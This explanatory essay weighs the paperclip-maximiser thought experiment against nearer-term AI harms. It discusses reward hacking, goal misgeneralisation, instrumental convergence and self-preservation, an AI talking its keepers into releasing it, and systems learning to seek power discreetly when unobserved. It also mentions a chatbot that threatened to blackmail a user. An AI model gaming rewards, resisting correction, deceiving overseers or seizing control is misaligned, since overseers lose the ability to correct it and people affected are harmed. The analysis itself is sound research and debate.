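# The paperclip maximiser, and whether AI harms short of extinction are the more realistic concern

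## What is being compared, and what "more realistic" can mean

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a machine with the wrong goal. Designers build a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, and tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. Many critics reply that AI is more likely to do society lesser harm, through lost jobs, propaganda, and institutions that people no longer control.

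Both worries were in the news in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined calls to slow AI development because they feared for humanity's existence. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Nine days later an Associated Press story, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), mentioned the paperclip idea alongside unstoppable disease and nuclear war. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* had already made the critics' argument when ChatGPT was first spreading, holding that AI was unlikely to enslave humanity but could take over many aspects of people's lives.

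The two sides are not quite comparing like with like, because Bostrom's story is about a cause of harm and the critics' list is mostly about effects, which have several causes. The cause in Bostrom's story is a misaligned objective, a goal that an AI system pursues and that differs from what its makers or users want. How bad an outcome is and how it comes about are separate questions, since a misaligned objective can do trivial damage and an obedient AI system could help a group of people kill millions.

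### Extinction, existential catastrophe and recoverable harm

"Short of extinction" is a loose phrase that covers both someone being wrongly refused a flat and the permanent end of human freedom. Bostrom drew a more useful line in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, where he defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself, either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects that people survive. Any other harm, however large, is recoverable, meaning that people can later repair it. Bostrom's examples of recoverable disasters are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade.

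Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, leaving most people to live very badly from then on. On any given day this regime and the ten-year Reich might look alike, and the only difference is that the Reich ends. Greaves also describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves the survivors at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever emerging again. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts unrecovered collapse of this sort as existential too, but adds that anyone who proposes such a scenario must explain why people would not rebuild.

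AI could cause both recoverable and unrecoverable harm. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025), a security researcher then moving from Google to Anthropic, points to landlords who screen tenants with AI models. The models make mistakes, and rejected applicants cannot find out why. Carlini thinks that errors of this kind, spread over a few hundred million people, could plausibly add up to a billion dollars of harm. A court or legislature could still put that harm right. Loss of control may be permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a definition in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This covers both kinds of harm, since control that is extremely costly to regain can still be regained. If regaining control is impossible, humanity might still survive, but completely and permanently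 marginalised.

A recoverable catastrophe can still be enormous. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. If they did rebuild, the war that killed 99% would count as recoverable, though it would be worse than anything in recorded history. Not everyone accepts Parfit's ranking. Greaves explains that it follows naturally if the value of a future is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, but much less clearly if what matters is whether an outcome is worse for particular people. Someone who rejects adding up welfare in this way may still consider permanent tyranny one of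 the worst things that could happen.

Existential catastrophes can also be hard to identify in practice. Greaves points out that an observer shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not know whether it was permanent, and so could not be sure that it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves still considers the concept usable, because if such a takeover has a high chance of ruining most of humanity's future, making it less likely reduces existential risk. The same difficulty applies to slow dangers, in which many smaller harms might weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock.

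### How a current model gets its aims

In the paperclip story, the designers specify the goal and the machine adopts it. Developers of current AI work less directly. They begin with a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable connection strengths, or weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network over weeks or months. For text, the network predicts what comes next, and when it is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that its prediction would have been slightly better. The resulting model can imitate most kinds of human writing and picks up traces of the writers' aims, but it has no steady disposition to be useful to anyone.

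Developers then train the model by reward, which is called reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score has two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its predictions serve as the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing the answer to a sum with the correct one or by running code through tests. Imitation, reward and the instruction a user later types together shape what the model pursues, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot fully predict or control the result.

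The weak point is the score. An objective is what someone wants done, and a proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for it. Training by reward nearly always uses a proxy, because nobody can compute "helpful" or "true" directly. Goodhart's law describes what tends to follow: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a city pays its bus company according to how many buses run on time. Punctuality is a fair sign of good service until money depends on it. A late driver can then make up time by skipping a stop full of passengers, which improves punctuality but gets fewer people to work.

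Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the same idea in symbols. Let x be a request and y the model's answer. Write r\*(x, y) for how good the answer really is, which nobody observes, and r̃(x, y) for the score it receives. The proxy gap is

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

A gap between the score r̃ and real quality r\* does harm only when it changes how answers rank. If every answer scored ten points too high, the better of two answers would still score higher. When the rankings differ, training pushes the model towards answers with high r̃ and low r\*. Early in training the two usually rise together. Under heavy optimisation the model reaches unusual answers that were rare in the examples behind the scoring system, and there the score becomes a poor guide to quality. Developers who train on human feedback therefore subtract a penalty for drifting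 too far from the starting model. The penalty limits how far the model can optimise for the score, but does not correct the score.

Reward hacking means getting a high score from a training or test process without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives two standard small examples: an agent in a racing game that spins in circles collecting points instead of finishing, and language models that write code just good enough to pass the tests. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a less artificial example, a model trained for legal reasoning. On 84 test cases held out from training, its answers had become longer, fuller of citations and jargon, and persistently non-committal. The proxy score rose without any gain in correctness because, according to the study, the model had "optimised correctly for the wrong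 objective". The pattern appeared in every task, and was weaker only where the questions, on consumer contracts, were already dense with legal language.

More training of the same kind may not help. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote a set of simple safety puzzles as text, each with a reward visible to the model and a hidden safety score. Without any training on the puzzles, models did well on the reward and worse on the safety score. Training on the visible reward widened the gap, because the models were already competent enough to settle on a high-reward strategy before they came across a safer one.

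An AI can learn a misaligned objective even when the score it is trained on is correct. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, but the agent had learnt something else that happened to earn the reward.

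Such faults matter more in December 2026 than they used to, for two reasons. The first is the spread of agents, which are models with the software and tools to carry out a task over many steps. According to Bengio and colleagues, agents at the end of 2025 could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Now they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and developers run large teams of them. During a longer task, an agent has more chances to stumble on a shortcut, and a person is watching less often. The second reason is the number of people who use AI. OpenAI alone reported more than a billion active users in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), so a fault that affects one user in a million would affect a thousand people.

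### Observed, probable, or understood

When people call job losses or propaganda "more realistic" than the paperclip maximiser, they may mean that the harm has already happened, that it is more probable, or that we better understand how it would happen. A harm can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others, and this happens more often than people making the argument usually acknowledge.

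If "realistic" means already observed, the lesser harms are more realistic. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media, for example, while the evidence on dangers from future systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. But this definition would favour the lesser harms however dangerous superintelligence is, because nobody can observe human extinction in advance and nobody would be left to record it. Observing an event also doesn't establish how much it matters. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and ruin them. Nobody intended this, yet Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse.

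Most people probably take "more realistic" to mean more probable, but the available estimates are poor. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects some estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any number a wild guess, but thinks the danger is a lot less likely than nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who has offered 10% to 20%, says of people who make such estimates: "They're just giving you their gut feeling." The estimates also cover different outcomes, since some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

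Bostrom responds to the lack of good figures by arguing that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. If you can't tell whether a cave has a hungry lion in it, the cave is unsafe for you, whatever is inside. He is right that we can't treat the probability as zero, but his argument leaves open whether it is 20% or 0.2%. Carlini thinks harms between today's errors and outright doom are "more likely than Doom" and still exceptionally bad, which is reasonable but also a matter of judgement.

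The comparison can also be unfair because one claim is much broader than the other. "AI will damage society somehow" is close to certain and "AI will turn the Earth into paperclips" is close to impossible, but the first covers a huge range of events and the second is a single story that nobody expects to come true in its details. A fair test would compare the chance that any misaligned AI system permanently takes control by some date with the chance of an equally definite social harm by the same date.

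A harm can also be well understood without being observed or, for now, likely. The effects of nuclear weapons are well known, but ABC News cites researchers at RAND, an American research institute, who concluded that AI could not at present cause their use because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if AI models became part of the decision-making chain. Reward hacking, by contrast, is realistic in all three senses, and it is the part of the paperclip story closest to current practice. The later parts, in which a system becomes vastly more capable than people and escapes their control, have much less support.

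In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that would help an AI system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Their verdict was "weakly plausible", which they stress describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over to real use. They suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to provide such grounds for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape would have to give it a real opportunity to do so. The evidence also covers systems only up to mid-2025. The review left out what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people hand over important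 decisions until oversight is no longer practical, so its verdict cannot be used to rank the paperclip danger against this slower one, which many critics of the paperclip scenario fear.

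## The paperclip maximiser: the argument step by step

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the short paper that made the paperclip maximiser famous, mentions paperclips in only two passages. The first is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. Bostrom argues there that artificial minds need not have human motives. One could be devoted to serving humanity and have no wish to rebel, while another could have a completely arbitrary goal, "such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and would resist any attempt to change it. The passage claims only that such a mind is possible and doesn't describe it causing any harm.

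Later in the paper, the machine's well-meaning programmers make "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and it starts turning first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom doesn't describe the mistake or say what happens to people, though they would seem to have nowhere left to live.

In the same paragraph, Bostrom describes two failures that need not kill anyone. The creators might build a superintelligence that serves only a select group, such as themselves, instead of humanity. Or it might bring about a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. A false utopia would be an existential catastrophe that everyone survives, as would permanent rule by a select group. Bostrom therefore considered outcomes short of extinction from the start, although he was thinking of what a superintelligence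 might do, not of lost jobs or propaganda. He also favoured building a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

### Bostrom's version and Yudkowsky's

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), may have had the idea first. His message to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003 mentioned an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, and put it online a few days after the conference ended. But academics submit conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom may have written his passage before Yudkowsky sent the message. The two men knew each other's work, and Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on other subjects. Yudkowsky remembers sending an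 even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. The general idea is not unique to either of them, since the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told a similar story about a machine that takes over the planet to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, has an encyclopedia entry on the paperclip maximiser. Over the years, the entry has credited the idea first to Bostrom, then to conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and then to Yudkowsky.

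A more important disagreement is about what the story means. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which people try to give the AI a sensible goal but it ends up with a different one that looks random to them. The most efficient way to satisfy this accidental goal is to make huge numbers of tiny molecules shaped a bit like paperclips. Editors at LessWrong renamed the paperclip maximiser a "squiggle maximizer" so that readers would stop assuming that somebody had asked for paperclips.

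The two versions call for different precautions. Better instructions might prevent Bostrom's accident, but they would not be enough to prevent Yudkowsky's, because bad instructions don't cause it. Yudkowsky's version is also closer to how developers now make AI systems, by training them instead of writing their goals in code. The agent that kept running to where the coin used to be is a harmless example of a system learning a goal its developers didn't intend.

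### The four premises

Both versions rest on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), gives the example of an arbitrarily intelligent machine that wants only to dance the Macarena, or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. A developer who trains a system for some task may well make it more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives.

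If the orthogonality thesis is false, and great intelligence always brings good goals, there can be no superintelligent paperclip maximiser. There could still be a stupid one, but people could presumably deal with it. Bostrom allows that a superintelligence might be better than people at moral reasoning, but insists that its designers must still choose its motives, because it could work out what is right without wanting to do it.

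The second premise is that the agent is a maximiser, meaning that it always prefers more paperclips and cares about nothing else. If it were satisfied with some number of clips, it would have no obvious reason to take over the planet, let alone space. It would also hold back if it wanted endless clips but cared enough about people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Without this premise, a misaligned agent may still do damage, but it need not use up everything there is.

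The third premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. Bostrom lists these aims as staying in existence, keeping the same goals, thinking better, inventing better technology and acquiring resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of the argument for survival: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". To explain why a machine would keep the same goals, Bostrom compares it to a true friend, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to hurt you because he cares about you now. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become something that makes fewer paperclips. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extends the argument to a machine that only wants to calculate the digits of pi. It too could use unlimited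 resources. People might get in its way, and their bodies contain matter it could use.

If instrumental convergence is false, the machine might make paperclips using only the steel and electricity it has been given. The factory would be pointless, but somebody could close it.

Readers can easily accept a weak form of this premise and then rely on a strong one. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will therefore seek power, and that they will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. The paperclip story depends on the third claim. Most people want some money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Gallow similarly notes that becoming a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he isn't trying to become one because he values the time it would take more than the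 money.

The last premise is that the agent is strong enough to win. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, and could kill, persuade or obstruct anyone who opposed it. Even on an isolated computer, it might talk its keepers into letting it out. In the LessWrong version, a machine of roughly human ability improves its own intelligence because a cleverer machine can make more paperclips, and repeats this until nobody can compete with it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and played it better than any human within three days. Go is a favourable example because a program can play millions of games against itself, but nobody can practise taking over a steel industry that quickly.

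If the agent is not strong enough, people will stop it and the harm will probably be recoverable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that having a reason to resist shutdown is different from being able to resist it successfully. However, strength and instrumental convergence are somewhat connected. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the idea that most goals favour power contains some truth but often predicts little, because you can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A seat on a town council would help with some goals and be a waste of time for others, but control of everything would help with almost any goal.

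### An agent that wants only a million paperclips

An obvious way to make the machine safer is to ask for a fixed number of paperclips. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to having at least a million paperclips and 0 to having fewer. It has made and counted them, but it might have miscounted, so it is 99.9% sure that it has enough. Its expected value is therefore 0.999. Counting again would make it 99.99% sure and raise its expected value by 0.0009.

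If checking has no downside, the agent counts again. If each further round removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, round n adds 9 × 10⁻⁽ⁿ⁺³⁾ to its confidence. That gain shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so the agent never has a reason to stop, even though it wants only a limited number of paperclips. It could buy better scales, then cameras to guard the warehouse, then computers to check the cameras.

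Now charge the agent 0.00001 for each round, to reflect the resources it uses.

| Round of checking | Confidence afterwards | Gain from the round | Is the gain more than 0.00001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.0009 | Yes |
| 2 | 99.999% | 0.00009 | Yes |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 0.000009 | No |

The agent stops after two rounds of checking. At a price of 0.001 it wouldn't check at all, and at a price of one trillionth it would stop after nine rounds. Even a very low price eventually stops the checking, provided it covers the things people care about. An agent that pays for electricity but not for other people's land will save electricity and use the land.

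The risk of failure can also deter the agent. If it is 99.99% sure of having its million paperclips, nothing it does can raise that probability by more than 0.0001. Suppose it could try to seize the world's steel industry. If it succeeded, it would be certain of having its paperclips, but if it failed, people would destroy them all. The attempt would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below one in 10,000, so unless the agent is overwhelmingly strong, it does better not to try.

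A true maximiser has no such reason for caution. If it has a million clips and a 1% chance of turning them into a billion billion, the gamble is worth ten million billion clips on average, so the maximiser takes it. An agent with a fixed target can still be dangerous, but whether it causes a catastrophe depends much more on it being almost certain to win.

### How wrong the goal has to be

The LessWrong entry warns that seemingly small deviations from human values could lose most of what people care about. Whether this is right depends on what "small" means, and Sienicki and Sienicki give a simple result that helps. Call a complete plan of behaviour a policy, and let Π be the set of policies that the agent could follow. Let G_H(π) be how good policy π is by people's real standards, and G_S(π) how good it is by the standard they actually gave the agent, with both on the same scale. Suppose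 that the two never differ by more than ε:

|G_S(π) − G_H(π)| ≤ ε for every policy π in Π.

An agent that chooses the policy with the highest G_S then loses at most 2ε by people's real standards.

Take a scale from 0 to 100 and an ε of 3. The policy that is really best, π_H, scores 80 by people's standards, so it must score at least 77 by the agent's. The agent will choose a different policy, π_S, only if that one also scores at least 77 by the agent's standard. This score can be too high by 3 at most, so π_S is really worth at least 74, and people have lost no more than 6. In symbols,

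G_H(π_H) ≤ G_S(π_H) + ε ≤ G_S(π_S) + ε ≤ G_H(π_S) + 2ε.

The result also implies that if the agent turns a world that could have been worth 80 into one worth 0, its standard must have been wrong by at least 40 about either the policy it chose or the one it should have chosen. Optimising the wrong goal therefore leads to disaster only if the standard is badly wrong about at least one policy the agent could choose.

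An AI that manages a small paperclip factory, with the goal of making as many clips as possible, might choose how much wire to order and how long to run the machines. For these choices, the number of clips is a tolerable guide to what the owner wants. Turning the Earth's crust into paperclips would produce far more clips, and the owner would not want that at all, but the factory AI can't do it, so the flaw in its goal makes no difference. A superintelligence with exactly the same goal could do it, so the flaw would matter even though the goal had not changed.

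Tests on weaker systems are therefore only partly reassuring, because the error may be small for every plan the testers try and enormous for one that only a stronger system would find. But a specification that is only slightly wrong for every plan can't cause a disaster in this way. If G_H, people's account of what they want, leaves out something vital, staying close to it guarantees very little.

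Some people believe that a sufficiently powerful agent will always find such an error. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, call this hypothesis Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and define it as the claim that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", will result in human extinction. They give an argument for it but don't say whether they believe it. The argument starts from the claim that people can't specify their values perfectly, because it is hard to define things like happiness or being alive in terms of basic physics. An imperfect goal then gives the agent a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take apart almost anything for resources. People need their bodies and their environment to survive, so enough disruption kills them. Finally, the argument holds that restrictions will fail against a powerful enough agent, which could work through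 other people, build other machines, break whatever enforces the restrictions, or do something nobody had thought of.

Kovarik and colleagues call this the weak version of the law because it covers only the limit of extreme optimisation. Nobody has a quantitative version, which would give the amount of optimisation it takes to cause a disaster and how this depends on the goal. Anyone deciding whether to build a particular system needs that information.

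They also doubt that a formal model could settle the matter. A useful model would need to include surroundings the agent can dismantle, people who can die, and restrictions that are part of the world the agent acts on. A toy model with "help" and "harm" buttons leaves out everything in dispute, but a realistic model would probably be too complicated to solve.

### Knowing what people meant

Many people's first reaction to the story is that the machine seems far too stupid to be superintelligent. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that a machine brilliant enough to remake the planet would not misunderstand a simple request so badly. LeCun has argued that nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards.

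The usual reply is that a machine could know what people want without caring about it, just as a burglar knows that you want to keep your television. The LessWrong entry accepts that turning the world into paperclips would be stupid for a human, who would be sacrificing life, love and variety. The machine doesn't value any of those, and it won't start to value them just because it understands that people do, since changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the "real intention of our request". This would prevent many mistakes, but only if the machine already had the goal of doing what people intended.

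The reply is logically right, but Thorstad's version of the objection is harder to answer because it concerns how people now give instructions to AI. He takes an example from Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. That is a natural mistake for a machine whose goals somebody has to write out as a formula, but language models take instructions in ordinary language and have learnt a great deal about what people usually mean by them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence with this goal, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It refused, on the grounds that the point of curing cancer is to save lives and reduce suffering.

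The answer shows that the model can infer what a request leaves unsaid. But it is weak evidence of what a powerful system would do, because a model trained to give answers that people like would probably give this one whatever other goals it had learnt. Thorstad accepts that a system wanting to disempower humanity would have no reason to admit it.

Understanding instructions also does more to prevent Bostrom's accident than Yudkowsky's, in which the machine acquires a goal that nobody gave it. Thorstad replies that the known examples of this come mostly from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learnt to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. As systems become more capable and train in a wider range of situations, he expects such mistakes to become rarer and less extreme, as they do in humans. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives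 a reason to doubt this. If developers punish a system whenever they see it seeking power, and seeking power often helps it to earn rewards, they may teach it to seek power discreetly or when nobody is watching. Much depends on which of these effects is stronger, and we can't determine that from the thought experiment alone.

### An agent with random desires

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe. Gallow tests this by granting two assumptions that help Bostrom's case. The first is that the machine has desires. The second is that, unless someone designs those desires carefully, we should treat them as if they were picked at random from all possible desires. Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent with such desires would be likely to do.

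In his model, the agent's desires give a number to every way the world could turn out. Each number is drawn independently, with no outcome favoured in advance. For each option, the agent weights the numbers by how probable the outcomes are, and it chooses the option with the highest total. If there are only two options, such as continuing to calculate pi or taking people apart for their atoms, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are.

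When there are three or more options, the agent becomes more likely to choose some than others. Suppose one option is certain to lead to a single outcome, while another could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability. The value of the certain option is a single random number, which may be very high or very low. The value of the uncertain one is an average of four random numbers, which has half the standard deviation and so is seldom the highest or lowest. The agent is therefore somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the probabilities of choosing each of three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

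Gallow finds two other tendencies, one towards keeping the same desires and one towards choices that leave more options open. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. An agent that made itself cleverer might even leave more to chance, since it wouldn't know what its cleverer self would decide. The tendencies conflict for plans that seek power, because power leaves more options open but also makes the future harder to predict. When a reader asked about this, Gallow replied, "I've no idea which of these biases will win out".

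Some philosophers dispute even the part of Bostrom's argument that Gallow supports, the tendency to keep the same desires. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that an agent can be rational about how it pursues its goals without preserving those goals. If they are right, Bostrom can't assume that a machine would protect its goals simply because it is rational, although training might still produce a machine that protects them.

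Gallow's analysis weakens the claim that catastrophe is the default, but it doesn't make the paperclip maximiser any safer, because the maximiser's desires are not random. It wants as many clips as possible, and steel and energy will nearly always help. The analysis does undercut the inference from "we don't know what it will want" to "it will probably want to take over", so people who expect a takeover need another reason to think that real systems will have dangerous goals. MIRI now argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to behave as if it has goals, and very likely to pursue the wrong ones. These claims are about what developers' methods will produce, so experiments on trained systems can at least provide some evidence about them. Gallow reaches a similar conclusion, asking for "less speculation and more careful empirical work".

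In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) goes further and argues that the idea may be too vague to have predicted anything about the real world. Arepo, who does not claim to be an expert, is right about a lot of casual usage. But the idea can be made precise for a particular agent, as in the example of the million paperclips, by stating what the agent values, what it can do and what it gives up by taking each action. This gives a definite claim about that agent, but not about AI in general.

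### What a thought experiment can prove

Erik J. Larson makes a broader complaint in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026). According to its summary, such thought experiments "tell us less about artificial intelligence than about our own intuitions and fears". He compares several older ones. Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill and finding only parts pushing against each other, with nothing to explain a perception. The young Einstein wondered what he would see if he ran alongside a beam of light. Newton saw an apple fall and asked whether the same force was pulling on the Moon.

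Newton's and Einstein's ideas led to theories that others could check by measurement, whereas philosophers still argue about Leibniz's mill. The paperclip story is more like the mill, since nobody has a superintelligence to measure. Larson's complaint is fair if people treat the story as a forecast, because a vivid story can make an event seem likely without providing evidence that it is.

A story can disprove a claim that something is impossible. If somebody says that any machine clever enough to be dangerous must also be wise enough to be kind, one coherent counterexample refutes them, however improbable it is. Bostrom's first paperclip passage uses the story this way. The later passage, in which the Earth becomes a factory, needs much more support.

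The computer scientist Toby Walsh prefers the older story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an excerpt from his book *God AI*, Walsh (2026) considers what could happen if somebody gave an advanced AI a badly thought-out instruction. According to The Point's *Build God, then we'll talk* (2026), a review of the book, Walsh thinks people are right to worry that AI could lead to human extinction.

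The Midas myth illustrates Bostrom's version well, in which people get exactly what they asked for, but not Yudkowsky's, in which they get something else. In Ovid's telling, Midas also recovers from his mistake, because he begs for help and the god who granted his wish lets him wash the gift away in a river. People who had made a paperclip maximiser would have to undo their mistake themselves, against the resistance of a machine stronger than they were.

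## Two goals given to AI systems in 2026: a famous proof and a security test

Minsky's version of the story is easier to compare with real events than Bostrom's, because somebody has now given an AI the goal in it. Minsky imagined a machine that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and takes the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. In LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. LessWrong says only that the idea "possibly" comes from Minsky. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that Bostrom discussed this scenario in *Superintelligence*.

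A machine asked for a proof may keep acquiring computers until it finds one, because another computer might always help. This is instrumental convergence again. A proof seems a safer goal than paperclips because the task ends once the proof is found, but if no proof exists, the machine will never have a reason to stop.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the Riemann zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input. The points where the function equals zero give information about how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. If the hypothesis is true, all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line.

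### How Claude and Alpöge proved the hypothesis

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each took on part of the work. Sumner contributed little more than messages such as "keep going". In all, Claude wrote 31 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

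Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line, up from a previous best of 41.6%, but it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. It then offered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it, whereas the machine Minsky imagined would have asked for more computers or taken them.

An expert directed the second attempt. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his letter announcing it. Alpöge writes that he planned to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the part of the real problem that resembled this setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter's timeline runs from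 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that Alpöge counts among the steps towards the proof, to 16 November. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the success to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. Alpöge is the main source on who did what, and he works for the company that makes Claude, so outsiders can't easily divide the credit.

They know even less about how much computing the work took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on a pseudonymous blog, complains that Alpöge didn't disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power was used. The output included 17.4 million lines of computer code in 175,187 files and an unpublished AI-written draft of more than 250,000 pages. The blogger had recently spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extras for a much smaller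 problem, and guesses that the Riemann proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation. The blogger is surely right that nobody could have done this with an ordinary subscription. The August figure of 31 million tokens covers only the attempt that failed, so it doesn't show how much computation the proof took.

Alpöge had released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of volunteers separately confirmed that Alpöge's code ran without errors. Volunteers then used two independent tools to confirm that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and put the proof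 through several checking programs by different authors. Two of those programs come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems rested on only three axioms, all standard in Lean.

This kind of score is unusually hard to cheat, because there is almost no gap between the proxy objective, that the checkers accept the proof, and what people want, that the proof is correct. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

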